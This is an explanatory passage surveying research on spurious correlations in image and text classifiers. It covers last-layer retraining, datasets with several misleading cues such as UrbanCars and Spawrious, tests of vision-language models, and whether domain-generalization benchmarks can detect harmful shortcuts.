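Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, asked when ERM should learn the core features well enough. They analysed a linear network with two layers. In their model, the label equals the core signal plus noise of variance η²_core, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance η²_spu. The training loss is lowest when the network relies on both, with this share of the weight on the core feature:

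$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{spu}^2}{\eta_{core}^2 + \eta_{spu}^2}$$

If the spurious feature has four times the noise variance of the core feature, α is 0.8. If the variances are reversed, α is 0.2, and the learned features contain a faint core signal mixed with a strong spurious one. A new last layer can amplify this mixture, but that amplifies the spurious signal too. Ye and colleagues proved that when the core feature is less noisy, long training brings the error after retraining to at most 1 + η²_core/η²_spu times the best possible, which is less than double. They also proved that the error can be much larger when the core feature is noisier.

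Experiments tested the prediction on Dominoes images with added noise, starting from ImageNet features. ERM training improved the accuracy of a retrained last layer when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, and reduced it when the core feature was noisier.

Most of the standard datasets favor DFR, because the core feature is a more reliable cue than the spurious one: the bird is more reliable than the background in Waterbirds, and hair color is more reliable than gender in CelebA. Arjovsky and colleagues' Colored MNIST is the exception, since color predicts the training labels better than digit shape does. ERM should therefore learn features that suit DFR less well on that dataset than on Kirichenko and colleagues' version, which has no flipped labels.

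Features can also be hard to separate in real images. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases show a colored patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To balance the data, Le and colleagues pasted patches into some of the malignant images.

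| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report an improvement from 64.4% to 85.8% with DFR, but both figures are for the group that was worst under ERM. After DFR, benign lesions without a patch are the worst group, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition is 77.7%.

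The patch may not have been the main problem. ERM was equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so its errors there look more like a result of class imbalance, since the training set had 14,445 benign images and only 1,914 malignant ones. After DFR, malignant lesions with a patch became the easiest group. A plausible reason is that pasted patches look different from real ones, so balancing the data introduced a new spurious feature, signs of pasting, that predicted cancer.

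Le and colleagues also found that, although DFR set 96% of the weights to zero, some of the features it kept respond to both the lesion and the patch. One of them responds to the lesion when there is no patch and to the patch when there is one. Changing such a feature's weight cannot keep one response and drop the other. The evidence is a few selected activation maps, which Le and colleagues concede may be inaccurate.

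When Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR to the detection of collapsed lungs, with chest drains as the spurious feature, it often didn't help. They suggest that the last layer was already weighting the features correctly. If so, the lower scores for patients without a drain have another cause, perhaps that those cases are harder to see.

Retraining the last layer also only partly corrects ImageNet models' reliance on texture. On images where shape and texture indicate different classes, a standard ResNet-50 predicts the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with the original texture removed. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%.

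### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues tested the claim on a wider range of data. They trained the features and the last layer separately, using either ordinary training or training on balanced data for each. They grouped their datasets by the main difference between training and test data. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| Main difference between training and test | Balanced training of the features | Balanced training of the last layer |
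|---|---|---|
| An attribute predicts the label only in training (spurious correlation) | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Some classes are rare in training (class imbalance) | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Some attribute values are rare in training (attribute imbalance) | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Some attribute values are absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

They conclude that ERM features are good enough only for certain shifts. The first two rows support Kirichenko and colleagues, since balancing helped only in the last layer. The zeros in the last row are weak evidence about the quality of the features, because when an attribute value is absent from the training data, there are no examples of it to balance.

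The evidence on attribute imbalance is less clear. Yang and colleagues' default setting has no group labels, so "balanced" there means balanced by class, and their definition of attribute imbalance assumes that the classes are already balanced. On MultiNLI, which they list as having only this kind of shift, DFR without group labels scored 63.8% in their study, against 66.4% for ERM. With group labels in the validation set, Kirichenko and colleagues measured 74.7% against 65.9%. The missing labels therefore probably explain part of the zero gain. The 1.1-point gain from training the features differently is weak evidence that ERM features can be improved.

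### Balance in the held-out data

Last-layer retraining looked even more powerful after LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported in 2023 that it improves worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data are as imbalanced as the training data. They called this a "free lunch". In 2025, LaBonte and Muthukumar investigated the reason with Hill and colleagues.

Their first hypothesis was neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of all training examples in a class towards the class average. The majority group largely determines that average, so a last layer fitted to collapsed features would favor the majority. The features of held-out examples do not collapse, so gradient descent on them might approach the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which some theory links to good worst-group accuracy.

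Hill and colleagues found little support for any step of this explanation. They measured collapse as the ratio of the spread of features within classes to the spread between class averages, which should approach zero. The ratio dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The retrained last layer was still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

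They then tested whether group balance could explain the gains. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately in the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, the ERM networks also trained on the held-out examples. Retraining generally beat ERM only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and it did worse when the held-out data was less balanced. A retrained network scored about the same as an ERM network trained entirely on data with the same balance as the held-out data.

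The correlation between the two scores averaged more than 0.99 on CivilComments and 0.93 on Waterbirds, but only 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, so balance may not be the only factor. MultiNLI also differs in that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. On the standard datasets, retraining on equally imbalanced data without any correction either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM.

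Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier result to how LaBonte and colleagues set up their comparisons. On Waterbirds, they retrained on half of the validation set, in which Sagawa and colleagues had balanced the backgrounds. Balancing that set by class also balances it by group, so the method benefited from group labels even though it didn't use them. On CelebA and CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues trained the ERM baseline by sampling each class equally often, which works badly on those datasets and made the baseline easy for retraining to beat.

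Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), another method said to need no group labels for training, also changes the balance. It retrains the last layer with a weight on each held-out example proportional to

$$\beta_y \, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}}$$

Here p̂ is the probability the ERM network gave to the correct label, β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in the class, and γ is a tunable constant. With γ = 0, the weights only balance the classes. With γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with p̂ = 0.9. Since ERM tends to fail on minority groups, this weighting emphasizes them, much as JTT's error set does.

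The method of balancing the data also matters. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got only 67.7% when they kept all the validation data and sampled equally often from each group, compared with 88.3% for DFR, which discards the surplus examples. The two procedures also differed in their penalties and averaging, but Hill and colleagues also found that discarding worked best for DFR on CelebA.

The claim therefore holds best for spurious correlations and class imbalance, when the model has learned good features from pretraining or a large dataset and the core feature predicts the label more reliably than the spurious one. A few hundred balanced held-out examples can then replace group labels for the whole training set. But someone still has to know which cue to balance and find examples where it points to the wrong label, and those examples must not introduce a new spurious cue.

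## Images with more than one misleading cue

Group DRO and last-layer retraining require knowing which cue to balance. The standard image datasets make that easy. Waterbirds has one planted cue, the background, and CelebA has one official cue, gender. Both have only two classes and four groups. Methods such as JTT, which look for exceptions to the cue, assume that a network learns the cue early in training. Several newer datasets drop one or more of these assumptions.

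### UrbanCars

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars to have two misleading cues. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country scene, with a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks.

In the training set, the background matches the car in 95% of images, and the object independently matches it in 95%. Both cues therefore match for 90.25% of the cars in each class, and neither matches for 0.25%, or about ten cars per class among the 7,989 training images. The test set has equal numbers of images from all eight groups.

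Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the two rarest groups, so Li and colleagues also score each cue separately. They measure how far accuracy falls below the average, weighted by the training proportions, when the background, the object or both are misleading. The table gives these differences in percentage points.

| Method | Cues labelled in training | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
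|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | None | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| JTT, first network trained for 1 epoch | None | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for 2 epochs | None | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

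Group DRO with only background labels nearly removed the loss in accuracy from a wrong background but more than doubled the loss from a wrong object. The reverse happened with only object labels. CutMix, a general-purpose method that pastes part of one training image into another, tripled the loss from a wrong background.

Each single-cue score is based on about 250 test images, so a difference of two or three points between methods could be due to chance. JTT's −13.3 is therefore not clearly worse than ERM's −11.2, but the reversals for group DRO are far too large to be due to chance.

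Labelling both cues helps, but the groups get very small. Group subsampling, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest, keeps only about 80 training images in total. Its average accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 97.6% for ERM.

Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, trains separate last layers on images with swapped backgrounds and on images with swapped objects, then combines their predictions. It needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to know both cues and be able to edit them.

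### Why removing one cue can expose another

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the trade-off with a linear model that adds up the evidence from each cue. A cue that is right with probability ρ adds ln(ρ/(1−ρ)) to the total if it points to the correct class and subtracts the same amount if it doesn't. The prediction is correct when the total is positive.

A cue that is right 95% of the time, as in UrbanCars, contributes 2.9 to the log-odds. Suppose the car's shape contributes 2.0, as a cue that is right 88% of the time would.

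| Features the model uses | Total when only the background is wrong | Total when both cues are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, background and object | 2.0 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.0 | 2.0 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.8 |
| Shape and background | 2.0 − 2.9 = −0.9 | 2.0 − 2.9 = −0.9 |
| Shape only | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the model stops using the object, it starts to misclassify cars on the wrong background, even though its weight on the background hasn't changed, because the object had been cancelling the background's effect. A worse score for one cue in Li and colleagues' table therefore doesn't prove that the model relies on that cue more than before.

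The lowest total still rises, from −3.8 to −0.9. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a cue can hurt particular groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. Group DRO's results on UrbanCars fit this pattern. The method still did better than ERM when both cues were wrong, even with only one cue labelled.

Alavi also tested the prediction on bird photographs, using a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Randomizing the background in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was wrong, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

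### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that had not been deliberately added. Many of the training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation images of cartons do. They created a test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a similar watermark to every validation image. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP models, which had not trained on ImageNet, also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. The web images used to pretrain some of them also include watermarked cartons.

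This is strong evidence that large networks pick up unplanned shortcuts, but the evidence of a trade-off between cues is much weaker here than on UrbanCars. For example, training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 points to 36, a difference of only three images because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. The accuracy lost over all classes rose only from 25.4 points to 25.9.

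### When the network doesn't learn the cue first

The errors of JTT's first network are mostly exceptions to the spurious cue only if the network already uses that cue and has so far learned little about the core feature. If it has partly learned the core feature, it will classify some exceptions correctly, and JTT will miss them. When an image has two misleading cues, the errors depend on which cue the network is using when training stops.

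Li and colleagues followed this process on UrbanCars by comparing an ERM network's predictions with the background and object labels. On balanced validation data, where chance is 50%, the predictions after one epoch matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. JTT's results changed accordingly. Stopping the first network after one epoch mainly reduced the accuracy loss from a wrong background. Stopping after two reduced the loss from a wrong object but increased the loss from a wrong background.

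Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, directly varied how quickly a network learns the spurious feature. In their SpuCoSun dataset, the classes are four kinds of scene, and the spurious feature is an object added by an image generator. Recreational scenes, for instance, usually contain sports equipment. In the fast version, the equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and a network takes longer to learn these as one category. Both versions have 16 groups, and the usual kind of object appears in 98.5% of each class's training images.

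| Worst-group accuracy | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| DFR | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Group balancing | 64.4% | 69.9% |

JTT, SPARE and EIIL all infer groups from a network early in training. SPARE clusters the network's outputs within each class, and EIIL looks for the split of the training data that most violates IRM's invariance condition. On the fast version, JTT was within a point of group balancing and SPARE was 1.9 points ahead of it. On the slow version, JTT was 14.1 points behind group balancing and SPARE was 7.7 behind. Joshi and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind perform poorly on slow features, but EIIL didn't get worse on the slow version, where it scored slightly above group DRO's 65.5%.

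SPARE had the highest worst-group accuracy of nine methods on Waterbirds, at 91.6%, but came seventh on both slow SpuCoSun and SpuCoAnimals. SpuCoAnimals is a second new dataset with two kinds of birds, two sizes of dogs and their usual backgrounds. SPARE scored 61.6% on it, 8.5 points behind PDE, a method that starts training on a small balanced sample and gradually adds the rest of the data.

Joshi and colleagues also found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grows with the number of groups, which they attribute mainly to the difficulty of tuning for many groups at once. Chance also contributes, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to underestimate the true accuracy. SpuCoSun has 12 minority groups with about 250 test images each. If the true accuracy were 70% in all of them, the lowest measured score would typically be about 65%.

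### Tuning on UrbanCars

Joshi and colleagues tried 16 hyperparameter settings per method on UrbanCars and improved on Li and colleagues' scores by 23% on average. The most important change was in how DFR compared with group DRO. In Li and colleagues' study, DFR was right only 44.5% of the time when both cues were misleading, 30.7 points behind group DRO, even with both cues labelled. Joshi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 81.9% for DFR and 78.9% for group DRO. DFR, which does well on Waterbirds, therefore probably appeared to fail on UrbanCars because of its settings.

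This doesn't rule out the trade-off between cues, because the clearest reversals occurred when group DRO had labels for only one cue. Joshi and colleagues tuned on all eight groups, which requires labels for both.

### Spawrious

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) contains 152,064 generated images of four dog breeds in six settings, such as snow and jungle. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. In the test images, each breed appears on another breed's usual background.

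In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds always appear on dirt or in jungle, and labradors and corgis on snow or a beach. Over the whole training set, the background identifies the pair of breeds but not the breed. A network still has to learn the difference between a bulldog and a dachshund, but it can use the background to separate bulldogs from labradors. The pairs swap backgrounds in the test set, so this shortcut gives the wrong answer every time.

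Each version comes in three levels of difficulty. Lynch and colleagues searched through random combinations of breeds and backgrounds and graded each combination by how badly ERM did on it, without a theory of what makes one combination harder than another. The table gives average test accuracy over all six datasets.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| IRM | 60.6% | 71.9% |
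| Group DRO | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| CORAL | 70.8% | 77.5% |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9% | 70.2% |

Group DRO, one of the strongest methods on Waterbirds, was 8.4 points behind the best method with ResNet-18 and 4.9 points behind with ResNet-50. CORAL and MMD-AAE both try to match feature distributions across environments. MMD-AAE scored highest with ResNet-18 but only tied ERM with ResNet-50, so the ranking depends on the network even within one benchmark.

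The comparison puts group DRO at a disadvantage, because Lynch and colleagues treated each training environment as a group instead of separating the exceptions from the other images. The many-to-many version has no exceptions in training, and group DRO lost its advantage over ERM on Waterbirds too when the training data had none.

### The same methods on four datasets

Alavi also compared methods on Waterbirds, UrbanCars, CelebA and the hard versions of Spawrious. PEEL, the new method, edits suspected cues in the training images and trains the network to make the same prediction before and after the edit. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. A dash means no exact edits were available.

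| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| JTT | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| DFR | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 93.5 | 94.1 | – | – | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 46.5 |

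DFR beat group DRO by 5.9 points on Waterbirds but trailed it by 8.2 points on one-to-one Spawrious. JTT improved on ERM by 51.2 points on UrbanCars, but it also increased the drop in accuracy caused by a mismatched object to 16.4 points, much as Li and colleagues had found. JTT did no better than ERM on either version of Spawrious.

The absolute scores should be read with caution because Alavi used one optimizer for every method and always kept the last epoch. With these settings, ERM scored 20.0% on UrbanCars, compared with 56.8% in Joshi and colleagues' study. JTT scored 49.8% on CelebA, more than 30 points below the score Liu and colleagues originally reported. Some of the gains and reversals may come from settings that suited one method better than another.

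### Vision-language models

If a model pretrained on images and text hasn't been fine-tuned on a benchmark's skewed training set, researchers can use the benchmark to test whether the model learned shortcuts during pretraining. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models without any fine-tuning. Larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with a rank correlation of 0.48, but on UrbanCars the correlation was only 0.05. For the amount of pretraining data, the correlations were 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars.

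Only six models were among the top 20 on both datasets, though chance would give about two. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to UrbanCars having two cues. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their subjects and in how artificial the images are. The result for size also depends somewhat on the wording of the text prompts, and a different set raised the UrbanCars correlation to 0.19.

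Chat models that accept images have similar problems. *SpurLens* (2025) gives the example of a bird feeder that leads LLaVA to report a bird that isn't there. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can tell that an object is present or absent when the surroundings suggest otherwise. Worst-group accuracy was 32.0% for LLaVA-1.6, 46.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 47.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. Fine-tuning the models to stop inferring objects from their surroundings raised all three scores to around 60%.

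In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for misleading cues in questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, instead of choosing a cue in advance. They kept 124 questions in which a misleading feature seemed responsible for the error, then generated ten new images for each, with the same feature and the same correct answer. The best of 15 models got 51.5% of these right, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions and 40.7% for guessing.

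Part of that gap comes from how the team selected questions. They kept a question only if the misleading feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for one of three models, and all three were among the 15 tested. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models.

Fine-tuning on some of the generated examples raised one model's accuracy on original questions with unfamiliar misleading features from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its accuracy on other questions fell by about 14 points. The model may have learned to examine the whole image, as the team suggests, but it may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was always wrong in the fine-tuning examples.

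### How artificial the newer datasets are

UrbanCars and Spawrious let researchers test situations that Waterbirds can't represent, but their designers still chose the cues and know every group. UrbanCars is also made like Waterbirds, by pasting cut-out objects onto scenes from Places, so it favors methods that swap backgrounds just as much as Waterbirds does.

PEEL's exact edits reuse the benchmark's own components, while its generated edits come from an image editor, as they would with ordinary photographs. In Alavi's results, switching to generated edits reduced PEEL's gain over ERM from 19.4 points to 5.9 on Waterbirds and from 74.1 to 52.0 on UrbanCars. Only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic check had changed the type of background.

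Spawrious avoids cut-and-paste images, but all its misleading cues are backgrounds. It also classifies combinations as hard based on ERM's failures, so a large gap between ERM and another method on those combinations is partly a result of that choice.

Researchers can also remove the extra misleading cues that made a new dataset useful. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses UrbanCars-B, a version of UrbanCars that, like Waterbirds, has two classes and only one misleading cue, the background.

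## Domain generalization benchmarks where ordinary training wins

Waterbirds, UrbanCars and Spawrious have test images designed to make a known cue fail. Researchers who study domain generalization train models in some domains and test them in others, mostly using images from different places or in different styles. They don't arrange for a particular cue to fail, and ordinary training (ERM) is hard to beat on these tests. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that well-tuned ERM did about as well on average on DomainBed as any specialized method. This result alone does not show that spurious correlations do little harm outside constructed datasets.

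### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks. It tested each model on new examples from its training distribution and on examples from a different one, then plotted one accuracy against the other. On most of the datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a rising line.

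The line is straight only on a probit scale. This scale converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The table shows R², the share of the variation the line accounts for.

| Training data | New test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object) | The same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
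| ImageNet | A newly collected ImageNet test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New camera sites | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera sites | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing the hyperparameters, training time or amount of data moved a model along the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data, but not off it. The models were still less accurate on new data, but improving their accuracy on familiar data was apparently enough to improve it on new data too. If models differed mainly in how much they exploited a harmful shortcut, the ones that exploited it most would score higher on familiar data and lower on new data, so the line would slope downwards instead of upwards.

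Miller and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether improving accuracy on familiar data was the only or best way to improve accuracy on new data. They also reported exceptions, including Camelyon17, in which models look for tumors in tissue slides from different hospitals. But Olawale Salaudeen, who studies these benchmarks, told Stanford HAI that there is a trend in the field to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

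### How large a shift has to be

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, which they also presented at ICLR in 2026, reply that most of these benchmarks cannot support the conclusion. A new domain tests robustness to a spurious correlation only if relying on that correlation does harm there. They call a benchmark misspecified if it fails this requirement. In symbols, let f_all be the best model for the training data and f_core the best one that uses only core features. A well-specified benchmark needs

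$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f_{\text{core}}) > \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f_{\text{all}})$$

An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes shifts that meet the requirement. In these shifts, either the correlation reverses in the new domain or its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

An invented example gives a sense of "weak enough". The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. The core feature is y plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature is m times y plus noise with a standard deviation of σ. In training, m and σ are both 1, so the two features are equally informative and the best classifier simply adds them. In a new domain its accuracy is Φ((1 + m)/√(1 + σ²)), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. A classifier that uses only the core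 feature gets Φ(1), or 84%, everywhere. The new domain is therefore well specified when

$$\frac{1+m}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}} < 1$$

| New domain | Spurious feature alone | Both features | Core feature only | Well specified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 84% | 92% | 84% | No |
| Weaker signal (m = 0.7) | 76% | 89% | 84% | No |
| Much weaker signal (m = 0.2) | 58% | 80% | 84% | Yes |
| Same signal, twice the noise (σ = 2) | 69% | 81% | 84% | Yes |
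| Reversed signal (m = −1) | 16% | 50% | 84% | Yes |

In the second row, a debiasing method that worked perfectly would score four points lower in the new domain than the classifier that uses both features, even though that classifier's own score drops by almost four points there, which looks like the effect of a shortcut. ERM deserves to win on such a benchmark, but winning there doesn't show how it would do if the correlation reversed.

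The example also shows why accuracy on the line can fail when the shift is harmful. Suppose three classifiers give the spurious feature weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. Their accuracy is 84%, 91% and 92% on familiar data but 84%, 67% and 50% in the reversed domain, so the best model on familiar data is the worst on new data. The ranking reverses because the classifiers differ only in how much they rely on the spurious feature. If they all relied on it equally and differed in how well they detected the core feature, both accuracies would rise together even under reversal. Accuracy on the line therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that a benchmark is misspecified.

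Colored MNIST easily meets the requirement because color reverses in its test environment. If color were right 80% of the time there instead, it would still be a better cue than the digit. The training domains matter too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes adding a fourth domain to the three in Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst domain stays far from the median if color in the added domain points the usual way, but comes much closer if color there is mostly reversed, because the model has then trained on reversed color.

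Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection built around real changes such as new hospitals and camera sites. Most of the datasets still showed accuracy on the line, and only a few were well specified. Stanford HAI reports that the team also examined CivilComments and found that spurious correlations are also a concern in text.

### The same dispute over tables of data

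Nastl and Hardt reported in 2024 that models restricted to the causes of an outcome did worse in new domains than models using every available feature. This seemed to undercut the idea behind IRM, that causal relations are the ones that hold everywhere. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three datasets with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model, which covered income, public health coverage and voting. Many of the features classed as causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most across domains, while many of the other features' relations hardly changed, so using every feature was safer on those data. The causal labels may also have been wrong, or unmeasured causes may have interfered.

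Machlanski and colleagues then simulated an outcome

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

where x is the cause, **r** contains the non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. With s still at 1 in the test data, the model with all the features won. With s at −1, the model with only x won. They didn't report values in between, but if x and **r** are independent and average zero, the break-even point is easy to find. The full model's extra squared error is proportional to (1 − s)² and the causal model's to s², so the full model stays ahead until s falls below 0.5. The non-causal relation has to lose more than half its strength before ignoring it pays.

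### Subsets where better models do worse

A benchmark's average score can also hide harmful shifts within it. In a hypothetical example, model A gets 90% on familiar images and model B gets 80%. The new domain has 800 images in which the usual cue still works and 200 in which it misleads. A gets 85% of the 800 right and 30% of the 200, while B gets 70% and 50%. Overall, A scores 74% and B scores 66%, but A trails B by 20 points on the images where the cue misleads.

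No one has labelled such images in most natural datasets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for them with an algorithm called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar domains and measure each one's accuracy on held-out familiar data.
2. Record which models classify each example from the new domain correctly.
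3. Choose S of those examples so that accuracy on them correlates as negatively as possible with familiar accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the choice.

Trying every possible subset in step 3 would take far too long. The algorithm instead gives each example j a number s_j between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

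The second term keeps the subset's size close to S. The table lists the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | New domain | Test examples | Subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | Other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
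| VLCS | Another photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita | Another camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. On Terra Incognita, it is 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images. On PACS, it is 0.81 overall, and the sketches that reverse it are probably too few to change anyone's view of the dataset. The chest X-rays are the only case in which the subset is more than half of the test set.

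A correlation gives the direction of a pattern but not its size. If a better model lost one point of accuracy on 77% of the X-rays and gained ten on the rest, its overall accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points, and few hospitals would prefer the worse model. To judge the harm, a reader needs to know how many points the better models lose on each subset.

### Whether the search creates the pattern

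An algorithm that searches tens of thousands of examples for a negative correlation will probably find one. Even if every model's errors were random, the better models would get some examples wrong that worse models got right, so the better models would score lower on a subset made of those examples.

Step 4 is the main safeguard against chance errors, which would not recur in models that the algorithm had never used. The negative correlations did recur in those models. However, the new models may still resemble the ones used for selection, since two ResNets of different depths probably make similar mistakes. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test using different architecture families for selection and measurement, such as ResNets for the first and vision transformers for the second. The pattern became weaker but did not disappear. They illustrate this with the chest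 X-ray data, where the pattern was strongest to begin with.

In other checks, random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so OODSelect isn't merely selecting hard images. Rank correlations, which a few unusual models can't dominate, led to the same conclusions. The algorithm chose the subset for each size separately, yet subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance.

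These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't establish that a spurious correlation is the cause, because labeling errors could produce a similar pattern. Waterbirds labels the western meadowlark as a waterbird, so any network that correctly recognizes it as a landbird loses accuracy, whatever its architecture. However, when the team tested vision-language models without training them on the familiar domains, the correlations on the selected subsets were positive, between 0.62 for VLCS and 1.00 for Camelyon17. This counts against labeling errors as the explanation, because models good enough to classify mislabeled images correctly should have lost accuracy on those subsets too. The team warns against treating the result as evidence that these models are robust, because the familiar domains and the selected subsets may both be new to them, or both may have been in their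 pretraining data.

The images in the subsets offer only modest support. The selected bobcats in Terra Incognita are often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones tend to be centered and in daylight. One category of lung-lining conditions accounts for 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. The team also had AI models describe what distinguished the selected images, but one description for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic". They concede that this approach doesn't yet give consistent results.

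Knowing the cause may matter less to someone repairing a model. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* explains that if a hospital finds a subset on which its model does badly, it can use that subset to improve the model for its own task.

### What the size of the shift does to a comparison

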